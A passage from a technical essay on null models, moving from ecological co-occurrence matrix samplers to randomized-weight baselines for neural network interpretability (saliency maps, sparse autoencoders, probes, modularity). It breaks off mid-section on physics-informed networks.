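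Ecologists have been slow to change. *Co‐Occurrence Patterns of Aquatic Macroinvertebrates in Laurentian Great Lakes Coastal Wetlands*, published after this criticism, still cites the low Type I error rate in Gotelli's benchmark to justify fixing both totals.

### Sampling the null evenly

A null model with fixed totals is reliable only if the program samples from it correctly. In 1998 James Sanderson and colleagues introduced the Knight's Tour, which fills an empty matrix one random cell at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. They argued that choosing cells at random would make all valid matrices equally likely. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (Fout, Fosdick and Hitt, 2020) recounts that this turned out to be false.

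The five three-by-three matrices with row and column totals of 1, 2 and 1 show why. One is a diamond, with a 1 in the middle of each side. The other four each have a 1 in the centre and another in a corner. An even sampler would produce each of the five 20 per cent of the time.

| Sampler | Diamond | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 20% | 20% |
| Knight's Tour | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Sequential swap | 25% | 18.75% |

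The Knight's Tour produces too few diamonds because five of the nine possible first cells, the centre and the four corners, rule one out. The sequential swap produces too many because four swaps are possible from the diamond and only three from each of the other matrices. This is the same bias as in the earlier three-species example. For the birds of Vanuatu, the pattern was significant with the sequential swap but not with the Knight's Tour.

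A program that always makes a swap produces null matrices whose C scores are slightly too high on average. The number of possible swaps in a matrix is its number of two-by-two checkerboards, which equals the C score times the number of species pairs, so the program visits each matrix in proportion to its C score. This raises the mean null score by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, making the test slightly too conservative about segregation. For the finches with both totals fixed, Ferkingstad and colleagues found a mean null score of 2.7, with 90% of scores between 2.5 and 2.9. That implies a shift of about 0.005, which is negligible compared with the gap of about 1 between the real matrix and the null. The bias matters most for small matrices, where the scores vary more relative to their mean.

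Better samplers now exist. Kannan and colleagues proved that counting the current matrix again whenever no swap is possible removes the swap's bias. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (Strona, Nappo and colleagues, 2014) describes a sampler modeled on children trading baseball cards. The sampler picks two islands, lists the species that only one of them has, and trades equal numbers in each direction. It sampled the five small matrices evenly, and it fully randomized a 100-by-100 matrix in fewer than 200 trades, compared with about 50,000 swaps.

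Extra constraints can still prevent a swapping program from reaching every allowed matrix. Connor and Simberloff's limit on which islands a species may occupy, for example, forbids some cells. Suppose that three species each live on a different one of three islands, numbered 1 to 3 like the species, and that no species may live on the island with its own number. Only two arrangements are allowed, and any single swap from either one puts a species on a forbidden island. The program never leaves the observed matrix, so every null value equals the real one and p is 1. Fout and colleagues show that swapping works with forbidden cells if these form a staircase pattern, but not in general.

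A sound test rejects the null for some random matrices, so checking a sampler requires many of them. Manly and Sanderson (2002) generated only one, tested it 20 times with Gotelli's swapping program, rejected the null every time, and declared the program "irredeemably flawed". Those 20 runs were repeated tests of a single case. Gotelli and Entsminger (2003), in *Swap Algorithms in Null Model Analysis*, could not reproduce the result. Their average p was 0.079, compared with the 0.041 that Manly and Sanderson had reported. They then tested 100 new random matrices and rejected the null for about five in each tail, as expected from a sound test.

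### What a benchmark for interpretability would need

A similar benchmark for mechanistic claims needs networks with a planted mechanism, to measure power, and networks known to lack it, to measure false positives.

The first kind is easier to find. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies 86 transformers with known circuits. For features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from directions they chose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 16,384 such directions to check whether an SAE scores higher on benchmarks when it recovers more of the true features. Such checks can expose a bad statistic. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction of the activations without learning the planted features.

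Certifying that a network lacks a mechanism is harder than certifying that it has one. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) comes closest to having both kinds of network. It is a set of classifiers for malicious PDF files, a known percentage of which its makers poisoned with a trigger that causes wrong answers. They know which classifiers they left clean, but they can't be sure that ordinary training never gave one of those a similar weakness.

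Networks with random weights lack most learned mechanisms, but they also lack everything else that training produces, much like Gotelli's fully scattered matrices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that need little compute, including networks with one block reset to random weights and checkpoints from partway through training. Any of these can serve as a null model. If the test networks are generated the same way as the null model, the null model is guaranteed to pass, as the fully random null did on its own matrices.

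A better test network would be trained and competent, with a design that rules the mechanism out. For the claim that a film-review model flips the sign of a word after "not", researchers could train a network that scores each word separately and adds up the scores. It would still learn that "superb" is praise and "awful" is not, but it could not flip a sign because no word could change another's score. Any sign-flipping a test reported there would be a false positive. Following Molina and Stone, the researchers could then vary one property at a time, such as the size of the weights, and see when false positives increase. For a noise test, they could take a network with planted sign-flipping and blend the weights responsible with random ones in increasing proportions until the test no longer detects it.

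Measuring error rates takes much more computation for neural networks than for matrices. If a test's false-positive rate is 5 per cent, an estimate from 100 networks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 5 per cent from 8. Even that estimate requires 10,000 runs of the whole analysis if each network is compared with 100 randomized versions of itself. Researchers can do this with small networks, but for the largest models they would have to use error rates measured on small ones, much as ecologists have used the rates Gotelli obtained from 17 species of finch.

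## Networks with fully random weights

A null model with fully random weights keeps the trained network's architecture and tokenizer but replaces all its weights with newly drawn random values. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on the same inputs, using the same procedure to train any probe or SAE. Randomizing the weights removes everything the network learned, including its word embeddings, features, circuits and ability to do the task. The comparison therefore tests only whether training produced the finding. Because so much is removed at once, a trained network can outperform the null model for reasons unrelated to the claimed mechanism (the Jack Horner effect), so finding no difference between the two is more informative than finding that the trained network does better.

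### The first tests, on saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest kind is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomization tests for the methods that produce these maps, so the test statistic was the similarity between a map from the normal network and a map from a randomized one. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

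Their first test randomized the weights. Starting at the output, they reset one block of layers after another until the whole network was random, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also reset a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. Their second test randomized the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

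Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests and passed. So did GradCAM maps, which highlight regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the layers. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With shuffled labels its maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit.

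For two other methods, the result depended on the statistic. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been reset. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high if Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the pixel values, but fell to about zero if they kept them. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to ignoring the signs in an earlier paper by the same group. They also objected to counting pixels that match the baseline image, which is usually black. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so these pixels get zero whatever the weights are and make any two maps look more alike.

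### What the critics disputed

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images had confounded the tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were sensitive to the weights.

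Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, they pasted together two photographs from different groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso in the trained network but both objects in a random one. It passed on these tasks, as the plain gradient did. This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it doesn't make the method safe on ordinary photographs, where a user can't tell whether a map shows what the network learned or what is in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of example maps that have to be judged by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on such judgements.

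A second criticism concerns what it takes to pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, noticed that guided backpropagation did badly on randomization tests but beat several gradient methods when they blurred the regions each map ranked as important and measured the effect on the network's prediction. They traced part of the discrepancy to the similarity measure. The structural similarity index compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

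(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their success in the test may be due to noise.

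Binder and colleagues also criticized randomizing from the output downwards. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after those weights are randomized. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, resetting one late layer can leave the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little. This objection applies to partly reset networks but not to fully random ones, which have no trained lower layers to preserve.

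Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the principle and proposed two fixes. One averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before the maps are compared, which removes much of the noise. The gradient methods then did worse, as expected from Binder's argument. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise explains a small part of the differences.

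The other repair drops similarity altogether. It sorts the pixel values of a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise when the network is fully randomized:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

An edge detector scores zero because its output does not change. Pure noise also scores about zero because it is equally disordered before and after randomization, so a method cannot score well by producing noise, as it can on the similarity index. However, this measure adds the assumption that maps of a random network should be more complex than maps of a trained one. These critics dispute whether the amount of change can rank methods, and the evidence supports them, but none rejects the idea that an explanation should depend on the network it explains.

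### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers published the weights from before and after training. For each network, they trained new SAEs on the running sum between layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 directions at a time.

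To score the features, they had a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) describe each one from the passages where it was most active. They then gave the model new passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 features from each SAE.

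The table compares the five variants of each network. Token entropy, in the last column, measures how many different tokens a feature responds to.

| Variant | Layer weights | Token embeddings | Description score (6.9B model) | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance | Rises with depth |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Similar to trained | Low |
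| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Learned | Similar to trained | Low |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training | Similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | Learned | New noise each time a token occurs | Near chance | High throughout |

A high average score depends much more on consistent inputs than on learning. The noise control keeps all the trained weights, but the word "papers" enters the network as a different random vector each time it occurs, and the descriptions became almost useless. They worked about as well for the step-0 network as for the trained model. The step-0 network has no trained weights, but "papers" always enters it as the same vector.

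The descriptions also seem easy to satisfy. On the model with one billion parameters, Heap and colleagues tried tiny SAEs that had only two directions per dimension and allowed only four directions to be active at once. These reconstructed the activations much less well than the standard SAEs, but their description scores were similar. Some other common measures, such as how much of the activations' variance the SAE explains, also did not clearly separate trained from random networks. Another popular measure is how much the network's predictions suffer when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It could not serve as a test statistic, because a random network's predictions are poor either way.

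Token entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages where a feature was most active and computed pᵢ, the share of the total activation that fell on token i. The entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A feature that is active only on "Fest" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of two bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later layers represented ideas that many different words can express. In the random networks, it stayed low at every layer.

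For the largest model, a feature in a re-randomized network responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company, and the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A feature in the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. But the trained network also had single-token features, including one in its first layer for "Security", so an average over features can hide the difference between trained and re-randomized networks.

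High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity, and in the noise control the descriptions were poor. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. Still, they needed no formal test to show that the averages overlap. They conclude that the averages are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

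### Why untrained networks produce readable features

A random network has learned nothing about language, but the text it processes has structure. The network gives each token its own random vector, and in high dimensions random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√d in magnitude for d dimensions, or 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each token's direction therefore overlaps little with any other token's. Each layer adds its output to a running sum that starts with the token's vector, so that direction is carried through the network.

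The layers' own operations also preserve structure. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. Researchers call this arrangement superposition when there are more directions than dimensions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the coefficients are the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE is designed to find this kind of structure, whether or not the directions came from training.

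Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also tested small random MLPs. They generated artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and compared it with Gaussian noise. The artificial data was much easier for SAEs to represent sparsely than the noise. After both passed through a random MLP, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely as well. Random layers may therefore create apparent structure as well as preserve existing structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Their noise control is some evidence for preservation, since its activations became harder to reconstruct with depth, but the layers in that network were trained rather than random.

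Adebayo and colleagues analysed an equivalent case for images, using a network with a single random three-by-three filter whose outputs are set to zero when negative and then added up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. In a patch of even colour, all nine outputs are the same, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge some are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes. The gradient map therefore shows edges for almost any choice of filter. Multiplying the gradient by the input shows the image even more directly, because the blank areas of a picture stay blank when multiplied by noise.

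### Weight sizes are learned too

Although training began from the step-0 weights, Heap and colleagues' two re-randomized variants resembled the trained network more than the step-0 variant did, especially in the total size of the SAE's feature activations in the larger models. They suggest that weight size explains this. Training changes how large the weights are, and re-randomizing a matrix with its trained mean and variance keeps that change while scrambling how the weights are arranged.

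The size of the random weights can matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a token's embedding has length 1 and each of 32 layers adds a random vector of length 0.2. If all these vectors are perpendicular, their squared lengths add, so the final length is √(1 + 32 × 0.04), or about 1.5, and the embedding accounts for 44 per cent of the squared length. If larger weights make each layer add a vector of length 2, the final length is √(1 + 32 × 4), or about 11.4, and the embedding's share falls to less than 1 per cent. Both networks are random, but an SAE would receive activations of very different size and composition.

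The suggestion is plausible because the step-0 and fully re-randomized networks differ mainly in the scale of their weights, but Heap and colleagues did not test which matrices are responsible. Their result is a small instance of the smuggling argument, since only the step-0 network, or a new draw from the same initialization, removes everything learned. A researcher who wants to know whether training produced a finding should compare against new initializations. Adding the scale-matched version shows how much of any difference is due to scale alone. The variant that also keeps the trained embeddings is a stricter null, since it preserves part of what the network learned about words.

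### Where random weights score clearly worse

Two earlier comparisons had a different result. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, and automated description scores clearly differed between the trained network and a random one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers trained on records of chess games, and found much more meaningful structure in them than in random transformers.

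Size may explain the first case. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively low among their smallest models, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that larger SAEs can learn more specific features, which are easier to describe. The SAE sizes fit this explanation, since an SAE on the smallest model had about 33,000 directions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and one on the largest had about 262,000. But the tiny SAEs on the billion-parameter model are evidence against it, because their features were about as easy to describe as those of the standard SAEs.

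In language, a rare word such as "serendipitous" nearly always expresses the same idea, so a network that merely represents different words differently already has a feature for that idea. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to single tokens in this way. Whether a knight's move creates such a fork depends on where the other pieces stand, which depends on all the earlier moves, and a random network preserves those moves without working out the position.

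This suggests that random weights are a weak baseline when the concept requires computation and a strong one when a single token identifies it. A feature for the word "not" is available in any random transformer, but a feature for sentences in which "not" reverses the meaning should be much harder to find there. Averaging over hundreds of features mixes the two kinds, and most of the features may be of the single-token kind.

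### BERT against 100 random copies

The untrained BERT described earlier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turned this into a statistical test, using 100 copies of BERT with random weights as the null model and probe accuracy as the statistic. For sentiment, the experimenters averaged each layer's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe on the averages. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

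They repeated the test for part of speech, with 500 sentences and one probe per layer to classify single tokens. This time only the middle layers beat the random copies. The effects were also much smaller than when measured against the usual baseline, which always guesses the most common part of speech. With only 100 copies, even the middle layers' result could not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve layers. The experimenters could avoid this correction by using the score of each network's best layer as the statistic, which replaces the twelve tests with one.

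BERT's layers contain information about sentiment, and its early and late layers contain information about part of speech, since probes recover both from the trained network well above chance. The random copies also contain much of this information, because it is linearly available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. For part of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise distinguishes the presence of the information from the trained model's gain over the random copies, and treats that gain as the quantity of interest.

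The random copies do so well on sentiment because a linear probe can learn a score for each word. Let vᵢ be the random embedding of word i and sᵢ the sentiment score we want it to have. If there are no more words than dimensions, the random vectors are almost surely linearly independent, so some probe w satisfies w · vᵢ = sᵢ for every word. Applied to a sentence's average embedding, the same probe returns the average of the words' scores. With BERT's 768 dimensions, a probe can therefore assign any scores to 768 opinion words. It learns these scores from the labelled reviews, and the random network only makes the words distinguishable.

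The tie also doesn't prove that training contributed nothing to the representation of sentiment. Accuracy on 1,000 sentences may be the wrong statistic. A trained network places "superb" near "excellent", so its probe could generalize to opinion words that never occurred in the probe's training sentences, while a random network gives its probe no basis for classifying them. A researcher could test this by holding out words instead of sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing the networks on a task whose answer cannot be read linearly from the tokens. For film reviews, the task might use sentences in which the same words express praise or blame depending on their order.

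### A null distribution or a reference point

Random networks often score well above chance, so they may not be a null model in the same sense as shuffled labels. Parra (2026) argues in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* that they are better understood as "a matched reference for what training adds". Parra trained 25 small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly and machine code, and measured how well a regression on their activations predicted people's brain responses to language. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and measured responses, averaged over layers.

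| Brain data set | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In Parra's study, networks with random weights reached a correlation of 0.274 with brain responses, compared with 0.266 for models trained on code. The random networks share the code-trained models' tokenizer, architecture and fitted regression, and these are enough to produce the score. If Parra had instead shuffled the brain responses among the sentences, the null scores would have centred near zero, and the code-trained models' score would have looked like strong evidence that learning to code makes a network more like a brain. On the same data, random weights account for 84 per cent of the score of the models trained on English.

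The study also had too few random networks to show a statistically significant difference in its main test. On Pereira-243, all five English models beat all three random ones. There are 56 ways to choose three networks from eight, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from ranks is 2/56, or 0.036, before any correction. Parra's main test, which allowed for variation among the random networks and corrected for twelve comparisons, gave a p-value of 0.145. The gap between English and code models on the same data was about as large, but it was highly significant because there were 20 code models. Random networks need no training, so using more of them would have taken little work beyond the analysis itself.

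*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* computes p-values from random networks with the same formula as for shuffled labels. The null hypothesis is that the trained network is exchangeable with the random ones. This is a strong hypothesis, because training changes weight sizes, embeddings and much else that could affect the score. Rejecting it shows that training changed the score, and the size of that change matters more than the p-value. Training can also lower the score. On Fedorenko2016, the trained models scored slightly below the random ones. The difference was not significant, but a test that counts only random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one cannot detect a decrease.

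Comparing a single trained network with random ones supports a conclusion only about that network. Parra trained five networks per corpus and treated both these and the random networks as samples, which allows a conclusion about the training procedure. When only one trained copy exists, as with the released BERT, a researcher can still report how far its score lies above the random networks' average and how widely the random networks' scores vary.

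## Randomizations that keep part of the trained network

Fully randomizing the weights removes everything the network learned, so researchers also use narrower comparisons. They randomize only part of the trained network, or use a network with different or less training. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much of the trained network they keep.

| Null model | Procedure | What it keeps | Question it answers |
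|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | Reorder the entries of each weight matrix at random | Every weight value in each layer | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their sizes? |
| Random singular vectors | Keep each matrix's singular values and draw new directions for them | How strongly each layer stretches its inputs | Does it matter which directions a layer amplifies? |
| Random blocks | Keep the embeddings and draw new weights for every layer above them | What training stored in the embeddings | Do the trained layers contribute more than random ones? |
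| One random block | Reset a single block | All the other blocks | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Early checkpoint | Analyse weights saved partway through training | Whatever training had produced by then | Did later training produce the finding? |
| Other task | Train the same architecture on something else | The general effects of training | Is the finding specific to this task? |

### Shuffling a three-by-three matrix

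The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors. The example below starts with a matrix that responds to only one direction. It then shuffles the entries, keeps the singular values but replaces the singular vectors with random ones, or swaps the first two columns.

| | Original | Entries shuffled | New singular vectors | Columns swapped |
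|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 1.11, 2.22, 2.22 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.11, 2.22, 2.22 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.56, 1.11, 1.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of entries | 9 | 9 | 13.89 | 9 |
| Root of summed squares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Singular values | 5, 0, 0 | 4, 2.56, 1.56 | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Row totals | 6, 3, 0 | 2, 4, 3 | 5.56, 5.56, 2.78 | 6, 3, 0 |
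| Column totals | 6, 3, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | 2.78, 5.56, 5.56 | 3, 6, 0 |
| Output for input (1, 0, 0) | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 1.11, 1.11, 0.56 | 2, 1, 0 |

Shuffling the weights and replacing the singular vectors preserve different properties of the matrix, so neither null is stricter in every respect. Shuffling keeps the one large weight, 4, but makes the matrix respond to three directions instead of one. Replacing the singular vectors keeps the strength of the single direction but spreads out the large weight, so no entry exceeds 2.22. Claims about a few very large weights therefore need a different null from claims about a few dominant directions.

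Shuffling also changes the row and column totals of the weight matrix, which measure how much weight enters and leaves each neuron. In this respect it resembles Gotelli's fully scattered matrices more than Connor and Simberloff's null with fixed totals. If training leaves some neurons strongly connected and others barely connected, that difference alone can lead a test against shuffled weights to reject the null.

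*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared several such controls on image classifiers to find out why trained and random networks differ in how well the input can be recovered from each layer. One control combined the trained singular values with random directions. In three networks, rescaling those values to the overall size of random weights changed R² by at most 0.001, so the spectrum's effect there came from its shape rather than its scale.

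But no single property explained the difference in every network. At least one control accounted for it in five of nine networks trained on ImageNet. The best control matched the sparsity of the activations in two of the five, copied the trained normalization settings in another two, and kept the trained singular vectors in the fifth. Preserving the spectrum therefore may not preserve the structure that matters.

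### Are trained networks more modular than their own weights imply?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether training divides a network into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters X₁ to X₁₂, and they scored the division by its normalized cut:

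n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the links leaving cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight attached to its neurons. The n-cut divided by 12 is the average share of a cluster's weight on links that leave it, so a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

They trained small, fully connected networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and compared each one with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. A network that beats all 50 copies has p = 1/51, just under 0.02. They also pruned the networks until 90 per cent of the weights were zero and repeated the comparison. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind.

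| Training on MNIST | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |

The result was clearest in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. About 70 per cent of a cluster's weight led outside it, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies, so these networks were more modular than the copies but still far from being made of separate modules.

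The choice of null changes the conclusion for networks trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them towards zero. These networks look clearly modular compared with freshly initialized ones, which had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, but much less modular than chance compared with shuffled versions of their own weights. As Filan and colleagues note, any unevenness in the weights can produce clusters, and a network with a few large weights among many tiny ones may split into groups determined by where the large ones are. With only the fresh-initialization null, we would have attributed an effect of the weights' sizes to their arrangement.

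A stricter shuffle moved only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, leaving every connection in place. These copies had lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffles, so the pattern of surviving connections is itself modular. The trained networks tested this way had even lower n-cuts, so modularity also depends on how strong each connection is.

Filan and colleagues also used training on another task as a comparison. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, but the networks failed to learn them. After pruning, the n-cut was 9.34, against 9.33 for the shuffled copies, and none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. When they cut the data to 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles (8.75 against 9.15). Memorizing meaningless labels was therefore enough to produce the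 extra modularity, though gradient updates and pruning alone were not. This links modularity to fitting the data rather than to any useful division of labour.

The same test gave less consistent results on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a deeper network trained with dropout and pruning had a lower n-cut than its shuffles in all five runs (6.34 against 7.98). Without regularization or pruning, its n-cut was much higher than that of its shuffles in all five (8.19 against 3.82). Six published ImageNet classifiers had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the statistical significance of the difference was a poor guide to its size. ResNet-50's n-cut was about 60 standard deviations below its shuffles but only 1.4 per cent lower (4.125 against 4.185), while ResNet-18's was about two standard deviations below and 7 per cent lower.

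In *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025) compared the frustration of seven trained image classifiers with that of three nulls, each keeping less of the trained network than the last. Frustration is defined by assigning every neuron a plus or a minus. A positive connection fits if its two neurons have the same sign, and a negative one fits if they have opposite signs. Frustration is the smallest share of the total weight that any assignment can leave on connections that don't fit. It was about 0.4 in the trained networks. Shuffling the weights within layers raised it, shuffling them across layers raised it further, and replacing them with fresh random weights brought it to about 0.5.

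The apparent effect of training therefore shrinks as the null model keeps more of the trained network. It is unclear why shuffled weights stay below 0.5. One possibility is that training leaves some layers with more negative than positive weight. Shuffling keeps that imbalance, while drawing new weights from a symmetric distribution removes it.

The reported p-values, below 10⁻⁵⁰, overstate the evidence because the 80 values for each trained network came from 80 searches on the same weights, not from 80 independent networks. With 80 null networks, the rank formula can't give a p-value below 1/81, or about 0.012.

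Wendin and colleagues also found that activations in shuffled networks sometimes vanished or exploded, and they excluded those networks from every test that required an output. Weight shuffling is safest for statistics computed from the weights alone. If the statistic depends on activations, a researcher should first check that the shuffled network still produces activations of a normal size.

### Place names with trained embeddings

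*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160m to test the claim that a language model has a linear map of the world in its activations. The experimenters averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name in an existing data set, then trained a regression to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. The statistic was R², the share of variation in the coordinates that the regression predicts for names it has not seen. For the null, they kept the trained embeddings and randomly redrew the blocks' weights 100 times.

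The embeddings, before any block had processed them, gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. The random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above this null.

Most of the map that a probe finds in the last layer was already in the embeddings. This is plausible, since training tends to give similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts, and pieces of place names often occur near other words from the same region. A researcher who probed only the last layer and compared it with chance would have found overwhelming evidence of a map, and might have credited the layers with computing it. The null with trained embeddings removes the embeddings' contribution from the comparison, leaving the difference between trained and random blocks.

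The map may still have been learned, because training also produced the embeddings. Testing whether it was learned would require a null model with fully random weights.

Beating this null is also weaker evidence about the trained blocks than it appears, because random blocks damage the information that passes through them. Blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45, which also beats the random blocks' 0.38. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. To support that conclusion, the final layers must score higher than the embeddings as well as the random blocks.

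Resetting one block at a time could locate the improvement. If a probe on the last layer loses accuracy when block five is random but not when block nine is, the finding depends more on block five. As with removing features, other blocks may perform the same computation, and a random block can disrupt the blocks after it.

Checkpoints avoid that disruption, since every block in a checkpoint has trained alongside the others. They can show when a map appears, and whether it appears along with some ability, such as answering questions about distances. But a single training run supplies only one network at each stage, and successive checkpoints are not independent, so they can serve as reference points but not as a null distribution. Computing a p-value requires several runs with different random starting points.

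### Networks trained on other equations

Networks trained on another task share more with the network under study than random ones do, because they have also learned something. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) uses both kinds to study physics-informed neural networks, which take a position x and a time t and output the solution u of a differential equation. Training penalizes the network for violating the equation and its starting and boundary conditions, without using the solution itself. The study trained 36 of these networks, three for each of 12 problems, all with five hidden layers of 128 units.

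One of the equations was Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

uₜ + u·uₓ = ν·uₓₓ

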